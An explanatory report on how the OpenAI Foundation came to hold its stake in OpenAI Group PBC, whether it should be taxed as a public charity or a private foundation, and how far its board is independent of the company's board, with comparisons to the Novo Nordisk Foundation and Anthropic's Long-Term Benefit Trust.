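# Governing a giant charity that owns part of an AI company: the OpenAI Foundation and its risks

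## What the OpenAI Foundation is and how it came to hold $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) is an American charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC (the company), the business behind ChatGPT, and owns a large minority of its shares. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. On 31 December 2025 its interest in the company was worth an estimated $167 billion, which made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. Twelve months earlier it had about $14 million on hand. The increase came from a change in the legal form of a business the Foundation already controlled, not from donations.

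### From research nonprofit to capped-profit company

OpenAI's legal history begins on 8 December 2015, when Delaware's Secretary of State received its *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015). A non-stock corporation has no shareholders, so nobody owns it or can draw dividends from it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

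By 2019, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit had no shares to sell to investors, so that year it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. This was a partnership in which the nonprofit was the general partner and its board had control. Investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on profits, and they all signed agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, ahead of their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

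The new feature was the profit cap, which limited the total that any investor could ever take out. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment. In Fortune's (2024) example, someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The widely known figure of 100 applied only to that first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and by 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing them as in the "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The same post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the caps would double in about four years, doubling the amount investors could receive before the charity started to collect.

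### What the charity lost and gained with the cap

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, though it still intended to drop the caps. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

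The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal, which is not quite the same as approving it. They set out their conditions in a California memorandum of understanding and a Delaware statement of no objection (together, the restructuring agreements).

Under the new arrangement the charity gave up its claim on everything above the caps and received ordinary shares, 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises very far. Some invented numbers show what kind of trade this was. Suppose that a single investor is entitled to the first $100 billion that a business ever pays out, and a charity to all the rest. If the business pays out $80 billion, the charity gets nothing, whereas a 26% shareholding would have brought it about $21 billion. If the business pays out $1 trillion, the charity gets $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion under the shareholding. The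 two arrangements come out equal at a payout of about $135 billion. Below that the charity prefers shares, and above it the charity prefers the cap. (The sketch leaves out employees, the differing caps and the extra share right.)

So the charity exchanged a claim on extreme success for a claim on ordinary success, and how good a trade that was depends on how likely extreme success is. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, considers an extreme case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI. With the caps in place, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, would keep less than 1% of that and the nonprofit would get the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, much less than the nonprofit would have received under the old terms.

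Altman justified removing the caps by saying that they made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that there are many strong competitors. Obsolete replies that the caps bind only if the company does extremely well, so nobody would spend political capital on removing them without seeing a fair chance of reaching them. This is partly right, but it understates how likely later investors were to reach their caps. A single-digit cap binds by the time an investor's payout reaches ten times the original stake, which requires a very successful company but not AGI. However, investors may dislike capped interests simply because they are awkward to price and resell.

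Critics also dispute the 26%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that control of the company alone was worth 20% to 40% of the shares, before counting any profit above the caps, and that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) rests on a representation that the terms were fair or reasonable to the charity "from a financial point of view", and shows that the state relied on information from OpenAI.

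The charity gained money it could use soon. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but also a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Its later review, Not For Private Gain (2026), credits the new shareholding with letting the charity begin to spend earlier. Under the old terms, the charity might have waited decades for a payout above the caps, or never received one.

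### What the $167 billion consists of

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity in the company and rights to about $26.8 billion in its shares, according to the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The New York Times obtained the filing and reported it in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times report at length.

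Both are estimates, because the company's shares do not trade on any exchange. The usual way to value a private company is to multiply the price per share in a recent deal by the number of shares. In October 2025 OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion (130 ÷ 0.26). Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%, valued at $135 billion, implies the same total. The $140.2 billion in the filing is about 8% higher than the $130 billion from October.

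The share rights appear to be the warrant that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes, a contract that entitles the Foundation to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price has passed that mark, the more shares the Foundation receives. If OpenAI started at $500 billion and issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. If the price falls short in 2040, the warrant yields nothing. About a sixth of the $167 billion is therefore an estimate of what a distant and uncertain payoff is worth today. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI had not published the number of shares involved, so outsiders could not check such an estimate.

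The company's reported value has since risen. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion in a round expected to value it at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, citing Bloomberg's sources. A 26% stake at that price would be worth $325 billion. The Foundation's stake is probably worth less, because the company has raised large sums since the restructuring, including $122 billion in March 2026, and new shares reduce the percentage held by anyone who does not buy more. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, before the latest round. The company plans to list publicly in 2027, which would give its shares a daily market price for the first time.

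The Gates Foundation held about $86 billion around the time of the restructuring, roughly half of the OpenAI Foundation's year-end figure. By the filing's figure, the OpenAI Foundation is also larger than Harvard University and the Lilly Endowment, the other giant among American private foundations. US tax law treats the OpenAI Foundation as a public charity, unlike Gates and Lilly. The closest match is the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Its holding company had about €142 billion at the end of 2024, or some $147 billion at the exchange rate of the time, before Novo Nordisk's share price fell steeply in 2025. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it draws most of its wealth from one business that it controls. Unlike OpenAI, Novo Nordisk is a listed company, so anyone can look up its share price.

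### Who owns the company and who directs it

The Foundation controls the company without owning most of it. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had 26% of the company, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. In an ordinary corporation, the other shareholders could outvote the Foundation. Its control comes from Class N shares, a separate class of stock that only the Foundation holds. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent before it changes its stated mission, sells material assets or creates new shares that could vote on directors. The Foundation could in principle sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as long as it kept its Class N shares.

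The Foundation's board appoints the company's board, which oversees the managers who build and sell AI systems. Most members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board.

According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty, to the charity, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The company's directors may also weigh shareholders' returns, except on questions of safety and security, where they may consider only the mission.

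The Foundation also makes grants. In October 2025 it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to limit the harm AI can do. It now lists three priority programmes, in life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy.

### Two jobs, one source of money

The Foundation thus has two jobs, giving money away and controlling the company the money comes from. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presents these jobs as complementary. "The more OpenAI succeeds as a company," he writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the more the charity's stake will be worth, and the more it can spend on good works. This is surely true much of the time, since a useful product that harms nobody benefits customers and shareholders and increases the grants budget.

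Suppose that the company has finished a new model, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, suspects that the model would help criminals break into hospital computers. Three more months of testing might settle the matter, but the delay would give competitors time to win customers, and the share price might slip. A 1% fall would have taken $1.4 billion off the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025, about 34 times what it gave away in grants that year. A director who thinks as a grantmaker may think of the vaccines and research posts that $1.4 billion could fund, but directors are supposed to ignore that loss when they act as controllers of the company.

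The restructuring agreements formally settle the conflict, since the safety rule excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders", which include the Foundation. But under the same rule directors must also consider the mission, and a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation serves the mission better. The money could therefore influence the decision without anyone openly breaking the rule.

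## Choosing the legal category: public charity or private foundation

American tax law has strict rules for charities whose directors might put a business ahead of the public, but most of them apply only to private foundations. The OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is a public charity. Any charity may call itself a foundation because the word has no legal effect. OpenAI chose the public category at the outset. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders believed a public charity "would be the most effective vehicle" for the mission. A law review article, *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), also labels the nonprofit a public charity in a diagram of the structure before the restructuring.

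### How the law sorts charities

A charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code is a private foundation unless it fits an exception. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify as public charities because of what they do, however rich they are. For example, the trust behind the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania controls the chocolate maker Hershey, but because the trust exists to run a school, the limits on business ownership do not apply to it. Some charities qualify because they support another public charity. Most of the rest qualify by raising enough of their money from the public.

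The reasoning behind this last exception is that a charity with many donors has to keep persuading them, and they will stop giving if it wastes money. A charity with one rich founder has nobody to persuade, so Congress wrote rules to provide some of the oversight that donors otherwise would.

The Foundation has one dominant source of wealth and little need for donors, so it looks like a private foundation. After the restructuring, some commentators speculated that it had become one. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* (2026), a UCLA law school paper, Ellen Aprill concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity.

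### How $167 billion in shares can pass a test of public support

The arithmetic is in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, where the Foundation filled in the test for publicly supported charities. The test is a fraction, measured over five years:

public support ÷ total support ≥ 1/3

Total support is mainly gifts and grants plus interest, dividends, rents and similar income. Public support includes only the gifts and grants, and only up to 2% of total support from any one donor. The 2% limit does not apply to government bodies or other publicly supported charities.

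For 2020 to 2024 the Foundation reported about $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in investment income, for total support of $8.87 million and a public share of 86.75%, far above one third. The cap on large donors could have changed this result. If one individual had given all of the $5.0 million that arrived in 2023, only about $177,000 of it would have counted as public support, and the share would have been about 32%, just under one third. The Foundation reported no gifts above the cap, so its larger gifts presumably came from other public charities or from many small donors.

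The $167 billion is not part of this fraction. Unsold shares produce no support, however much they rise in value. If the Foundation sells some, the gain does not count either, because the law excludes capital gains from total support. The shares were also not a gift, since the charity received them in exchange for rights it already had. The company's profits would enter the calculation only if it paid them out as dividends. A charity can therefore own a quarter of one of the world's most valuable companies and pass the test with a few million dollars in donations.

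### What could end that status

The Foundation's public support percentage of 86.75% leaves less margin than it appears to. With $7.69 million of public support, the Foundation stays above one third only while its total support is below about $23.1 million. On the 2020 to 2024 figures, another $14.2 million of investment income would have been enough to push it below one third, and a dividend worth 0.01% of its equity would have brought in that much.

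The company is still raising tens of billions of dollars from investors and is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so interest is the more immediate risk. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. If it sold $1 billion of shares to pay for this and kept the proceeds in the bank at 4%, the gain on the sale would be harmless, but the interest would exceed $14 million in a little over four months.

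A large gift from the company would also lower the public support fraction, since all of it would count in total support but only a small part in public support. The $5.0 million given in 2023 leaves the five-year window in 2028, after which the Foundation will need newer donations in the numerator.

The law gives charities leeway in two ways. A charity that passes the public support test in one year keeps its status through the next, even if it fails that year. And a charity that gets between 10% and one third of its support from the public can still qualify if other circumstances show that it is public in character. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers factors such as whether the charity seeks donations from the public and whether its board represents the community. A board made up mostly of the company's directors would weaken the charity's case.

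The Foundation can probably avoid the problem with some planning. It could sell shares only as grants fall due, give shares directly to the charities it supports, or move money into investments that grow without paying income. Gifts from other public charities would also help, because they count in full toward the test. The test was meant to make charities answerable to the public, but none of these steps would make the Foundation more so.

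### Why Congress wrote stricter rules for private foundations

The stricter rules grew out of a report on private foundations that the US Treasury sent to the Senate Finance Committee in 1965. The Treasury thought most foundations behaved well, but it had found donors who borrowed from their own foundations or sold them property, and families who used foundations to keep control of companies. It also described how a donor could give shares in the family company, deduct their value from taxable income at once, and go on running the company. If the company paid little or no dividend, the charity might wait many years for money to spend.

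The Treasury also feared that managers of foundations that owned businesses would focus on the business and neglect the charity, and that the business would have an unfair advantage over competitors because its owner was tax-exempt and in no hurry for a return.

Congress acted on most of this in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. By then it had also come to object to the Ford Foundation paying for a voter registration drive in Cleveland before a mayoral election and giving grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination. The Act therefore restricted what foundations could fund as well as what they could own. The James Irvine Foundation, for example, had to give up its majority stake in the Irvine Company, a large California landowner, and sold it in 1977.

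The tax complaint mostly does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because nobody took a deduction for giving it $140 billion of stock. The complaint about delay does apply, since the foundation's wealth is in shares that pay no income and it spends a small fraction of their value. The worry about divided attention also applies, in a stronger form than the Treasury had in mind, because controlling the business is part of this charity's purpose.

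### The rules side by side

The Act enforces its rules mainly through special taxes that work as penalties. The exception is a small tax on investment income, which every ordinary private foundation pays. In 1996, Congress added the penalty on excess benefits that public charities give their insiders. The table gives the general rules and leaves out many exceptions.

| Subject | Private foundation | Publicly supported charity |
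|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | Must spend about 5% of its investment assets a year on charity; 30% tax on any shortfall | No minimum |
| Owning a business | Together with its insiders, may hold up to 20% of the voting stock; 10% tax on the excess, then 200% if it does not sell | No general limit |
| Dealings with insiders | May not buy from, sell to, lend to or rent from them, even on fair terms; may pay reasonable salaries | May deal on fair terms; an insider who gets too much pays 25% of the excess, then 200% if they do not return it |
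| Risky investments | 10% tax on investments that endanger its charitable purpose | State law requires directors to invest prudently |
| Restricted grants | 20% tax on spending for lobbying, on grants to individuals without IRS-approved procedures, and on unsupervised grants to most non-charities | May lobby within limits; needs no advance approval for grants to individuals, though all grants must serve a charitable purpose |
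| Investment income | 1.39% tax, including on gains from selling shares | No such tax |

Some of these differences would matter little to the Foundation. If it sold $10 billion of shares and nearly all of that was gain, the investment tax would be about $139 million. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a 10% rate for the largest foundations, which would have raised the tax to $1 billion, but the Senate removed that provision. The rule on risky investments is also less of a threat than it sounds, because it applies to investments that a foundation's managers choose to make and generally not to shares that a donor gave it.

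Based on the value at the end of 2025, the 5% payout rule would require the Foundation to distribute roughly $8 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion or more it has planned.

The ban on dealings with insiders would extend beyond the Foundation's own contracts to indirect deals, including many transactions between its insiders and a business it controls. A director whose own firm did business with the company could violate the ban even if the price was fair. For a public charity, the same contract is lawful as long as the director gets no more than a fair exchange. The IRS presumes that a price is reasonable if directors without a conflict approved it using evidence about comparable deals and recorded their reasons.

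The limits on lobbying could also constrain the Foundation, since AI policy is a natural subject for a charity with its mission. In the 2024 return, the Foundation answered yes when asked whether it had either lobbied or chosen to have its lobbying measured against a fixed dollar limit. It reported no fees for lobbyists.

### Why reclassification would threaten control

The Foundation's Class N shares are a bigger obstacle to meeting the 20% limit than its 26% stake, which exceeds the limit by six percentage points. Under Treasury regulations, the size of a holding of voting stock normally depends on its power to elect directors. In the regulations' example, a foundation that owns a fifth of a class of shares that elects three of a company's eight directors holds 7.5% of the voting stock (one fifth of 37.5%). The OpenAI Foundation owns all of a class that appoints all of the company's directors,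 so by the same method it holds 100%.

So selling ordinary shares would not cure the breach. The Foundation would have to give up most of its power to choose the board, and somebody else would run the company. It might still keep its whole financial stake, because the law lets a foundation hold non-voting shares as long as its insiders have no more than 20% of the vote. If the ordinary shares gained the right to elect directors, the Foundation's 26% would exceed the general limit, but it could still keep them if unrelated outsiders effectively controlled the business, because the limit then rises to 35%.

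A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift or bequest has five years to dispose of the excess, and the IRS can allow five more for an unusually large or complicated holding. A reclassified charity would presumably ask for similar treatment. It would also have to deal with the two attorneys general, who made the Class N shares a condition of the restructuring, because federal tax law would be forcing it to give up control that the states had insisted it keep. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any reduction in the rights attached to those shares, according to Not For Private Gain's review of the agreements.

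Congress has made one exception for charities that own whole companies. The actor Paul Newman left the food company Newman's Own to a foundation in 2008, and the foundation faced a deadline of late 2018 to sell most of it. Early that year Congress exempted businesses that meet three main conditions:

- The foundation owns all the voting stock, and did not buy it.
- The business pays all its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of each year.
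- The business is independent of the foundation's major donors and their families, and most of the foundation's directors are not directors or officers of the business.

The OpenAI Foundation could perhaps argue that it meets the first condition, since nobody else's shares carry the right to appoint directors. It cannot meet the second with a 26% stake, because the other investors would not agree to give all the profits to the charity. It also cannot meet the third while nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board. Congress wrote the exception for a salad dressing business with a single owner, and it does not cover a company that has to raise billions from outside investors.

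### Should it be a private foundation?

The case for reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation starts with its resemblance to one. It gives grants from one enormous fortune, and it passes the public support test only because the calculation excludes that fortune. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), that a charity of this size with no duty to distribute its resources deserves everyone's attention. His foundation has to meet the 5% rule, and it gave up its company under the 1969 Act.

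The fixed rules for private foundations also suit regulators with few resources. Aprill and Chan Loui warn in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that depleted budgets will make it hard for state and federal regulators to weigh in effectively. An official can check whether a foundation spent 5% of its assets, or lent money to a director, far more easily than whether the directors of a public charity gave the mission enough weight.

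But as a private foundation, the OpenAI Foundation would lose control of the company. In 1965 the Treasury feared, among other things, that a charity would be distracted by a business it owned for the income. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business*, a recent article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, separates that case from one in which a charity controls a business to keep it faithful to a social mission. Darryll Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, quotes the article's summary, which criticises US law for limiting private foundations strictly while letting other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against outside investors. The OpenAI Foundation fits both cases. The ownership limit might make sense for it as an investor, but would leave it unable to supervise the company. If the worry is that investors will push the company away from its mission, it makes little sense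 to remove the one shareholder with a legal duty to that mission.

This objection is strong only if the Foundation uses its control. If it never overrules the company on anything important, the public would lose little from the Foundation losing that control and would gain billions of dollars a year in grants. The case for reclassification therefore depends on being fairly pessimistic about the Foundation as a supervisor.

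But Congress could impose a minimum payout and a tighter ban on insider dealings on very large public charities without also imposing the ownership limit. The law already mixes the categories in places. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute keeps its status as a public charity by spending at least 3.5% of its endowment on medical research each year. In 2006 Congress extended the ownership limit to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that donors help to direct, and to some charities that exist to support others. The Foundation's directors could also adopt a payout rate and a stricter policy on insiders without any change in the law. This seems better than reclassification, though the directors could later reverse any policy they adopted voluntarily.

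Classifying charities better would not settle everything, because Aprill also has concerns about some rules that apply to both private foundations and public charities. Congress may act on gifts of stock, for example. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to give large amounts of stock after their companies go public. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* reports Aprill's point that such donors benefit twice, because they deduct the full market value of the shares and never pay tax on the gain. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue, and this objection is now part of a wider debate about the oversight of tax-exempt organizations.

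Neither category generally requires a charity's directors to be independent of a company it controls. The Newman's Own exception does, but an ordinary private foundation may share its whole board with a business if the foundation's stake stays within the ownership limit. Changing the OpenAI Foundation's category would still let the same people sit on both boards.

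## Separating the charity's board from the company's board

The company needs the Foundation's written consent before it creates new shares that could vote on directors. Suppose an investor offers the company $20 billion for a special class of shares with the right to elect one member of its board. The company's directors accept because they need the money for computing power. The deal would end the Foundation's sole power to choose the company's board, so the Foundation's directors must then decide whether to refuse consent, even though most of them have just voted for the deal as directors of the company.

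A dual director, meaning someone who sits on both boards, can in theory vote for a deal on the company's board and against it on the charity's board an hour later. If the deal is not a safety question, the director may weigh shareholders' returns against the mission in the first vote, but owes loyalty only to the charity and its mission in the second. By the second vote, though, the director has heard the managers' case, helped settle the price and taken advice from the company's lawyers. Voting no would also mean undoing what the same colleagues had just decided.

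In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors were dual directors. If consent takes a simple majority, six votes are enough. If both Foundation-only directors opposed the deal, it would still pass unless at least four dual directors also opposed it.

Delaware's courts hold a director who sits on two boards to the full duties owed to each. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal directors who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's own information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share. Signal offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Signal, and remarked that the result could have been entirely different if a committee of UOP's independent directors had negotiated the deal. Signal was a parent taking advantage of a company it controlled,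 and the worry at OpenAI is that the company will have too much influence over its parent, but a committee of directors loyal to only one side would help in either case.

### Who sits on which board

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) profiles the eight directors in office in June 2026. Three more had joined by mid-September.

| Foundation director | Role on the company's board | Background and business ties |
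|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chair | Runs Sierra, an AI startup |
| Sam Altman | Director | The company's chief executive; no OpenAI shares, but stakes in some 400 other companies |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
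| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Founded Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock now owns |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony |
| David Vélez | Director | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Director | Chief executive of the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer | Heads machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
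| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | AI safety researcher and US government adviser; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation recommended them for their charitable work and their experience of running large institutions through technological change. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public. Both explanations may be true, since Vince's experience as a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs is useful for oversight and for a company about to list.

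Not For Private Gain objects that both men run firms that are important enough as customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. It also judges that most of the directors are entangled in some way with OpenAI's business, as customers or through other interests in the industry.

How much a customer tie matters depends on its size, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Stock exchange rules on such ties are lenient. Under the New York Stock Exchange's test, an executive of a customer cannot count as an independent director if the customer pays the listed company more than $1 million a year or 2% of the customer's own revenue, whichever is greater. BNY took in about $18.6 billion in 2024, so it could pay OpenAI some $370 million a year before that test disqualified Vince. The contracts probably matter little to either bank. A chief executive whose staff rely on a model might still be reluctant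 to see the SSC withdraw it, but this seems a weaker influence than a seat on the company's own board.

### What the restructuring agreements require

The agreements require independent directors at the company but let the company decide who is independent. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, a majority of the company's directors must be neither employees nor managers, and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only manager on the board, so the company easily meets this standard unless its directors decide that some of their own business ties disqualify them. The memorandum sets no such standard for the Foundation's board.

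The company must also set up audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees made up only of independent directors. It must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies. When Not For Private Gain reviewed compliance in September 2026, OpenAI had not said who sat on these committees or disclosed the details of its conflict policy.

These conditions will matter more once the company's shares trade publicly. American exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt a company if one holder has more than half of the votes for its board. The Foundation has all of those votes, so the company could probably claim the exemption. The requirement would then come mainly from the restructuring agreements.

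Dual directors must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers who know corporate and nonprofit governance, so a company employee helps teach directors when they may have to refuse what the company wants. The outside lawyers reduce this problem if the Foundation chooses them, but the memorandum does not specify who does. Training can also only remind directors which duty applies, and they will still remember what they heard or argued for at the company's meeting.

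The company's other shareholders also have some power over dual directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, the investors would need about 90% of the other shares. If new share issues had reduced the stake to 20%, they would need about 83%. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so the investors' power is weak. But a director who often sides with the charity still risks losing the company seat, while one who often sides with the company faces no comparable risk as long as dual directors control the Foundation's vote.

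### Paul Christiano and the second separate seat

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's notice is better evidence of his role than Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, which described him as a director of both the Foundation and the company. Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

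Christiano wrote in a social media post that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Whether Christiano fills the second separate seat depends on which state's wording applies. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, would not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed in October 2025, one of the seven people then on both boards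 had to leave the company's board, and none is known to have done so. If it means in office at the deadline a year later, Christiano counts.

OpenAI seems to have meant the condition in the stricter sense, since it promised that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. But Christiano had no company seat to transition from. The Foundation said only that his appointment "builds on" the structure agreed with the attorneys general, and neither attorney general appears to have commented publicly on whether the appointment meets the condition.

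The wording matters in practice. If one of the original dual directors had moved and nobody had joined, the Foundation would have had eight directors, six of them dual. Two of those six could have blocked a consent by siding with the two separate directors. The Foundation instead added Christiano and two dual directors, so blocking a consent now takes four out of nine.

Christiano does, though, have close to the expertise the critics wanted. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain asked for a new, independent director with knowledge relevant to safety oversight. Moving a financier or a lawyer off the company's board would not have met that request. The attorneys general could reasonably welcome Christiano's appointment and still ask a director who sits on both boards to leave the company's.

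In either case, the memorandum guarantees the SSC's chair full rights to attend the company's board and committee meetings and to receive what its directors receive, but it does not guarantee these rights to the second separate director. Christiano's access as an observer may therefore depend on arrangements that the company could change.

### Does overlap prevent fragmented governance?

OpenAI says it shares directors between the two boards because the mission and commercial success should advance together, and because overlap will "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since two boards with different members could give managers contradictory instructions or delay a financing while each waited for the other. Directors who never attend the company's meetings may also learn about a problem too late to act on it.

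The argument would be convincing if the Foundation owned the whole company, but outsiders own most of it. Parent organizations often put the same people on the board of a wholly owned subsidiary, and this does little harm because both boards serve one owner. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a separate right of consent because OpenAI's two boards might want different things, and that right protects nobody if the boards never disagree.

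OpenAI's own arrangements also show how to keep a director who sits only on the charity's board informed about the company. Kolter gets the company's papers and attends its meetings but does not vote there. If this works for the chair of the SSC, it should probably work for five or six others.

Overlap between the two boards most weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. If nine directors sat on both boards, the Foundation's board would have to vote to remove its own members from the company's board in order to replace it. Not For Private Gain argues that if the dual directors are loyal mainly to the company, this power would be "effectively meaningless" as a check. It would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports similar fears among experts that the company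 could end up in control.

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim was too strong, or has since become so, because Kolter has testified that the SSC formally requested two delays to model releases. But Kolter is one of the two directors who have no vote on the company's board. There is no comparable publicly known case of the full Foundation board refusing the company something.

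### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over Novo Nordisk's board in late 2025. Through its holding company, Novo Holdings, the foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights. The foundation has its own board and chief executive. Denmark's committee on foundation governance recommends that a foundation's directors not also sit on the board of a business it controls, unless that business is a wholly owned holding company. Foundations must follow this advice or explain why they do not.

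In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and its share price was falling fast. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer. By October the foundation and the company's board disagreed openly. The board wanted to add some new skills and keep most of its members, while the foundation wanted a larger and faster change. The chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected new directors and made Sørensen chair. The head of Novo Holdings and the employees' representatives stayed on.

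The foundation could act within a few weeks because it had formed its own view. Its directors did not have to vote to remove themselves, and the people who disagreed with them sat on another board, so everyone could see the disagreement. At OpenAI, nine people would each have to weigh both sides of the same dispute privately.

Still, this was a dispute about commercial performance, in which the foundation's financial interest and its supervisory role favored the same decision. We can't infer from it whether a foundation would be as decisive if the right decision made it poorer. The outcome also weakened the separation that had made it possible, because it left Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company, contrary to the usual Danish advice. If the new strategy fails, the foundation's board will have to judge its own chair's work.

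### Anthropic: trustees without shares

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares with the power to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow in stages, reaching a majority within four years. Its early choices included, in 2024, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and, in 2025, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

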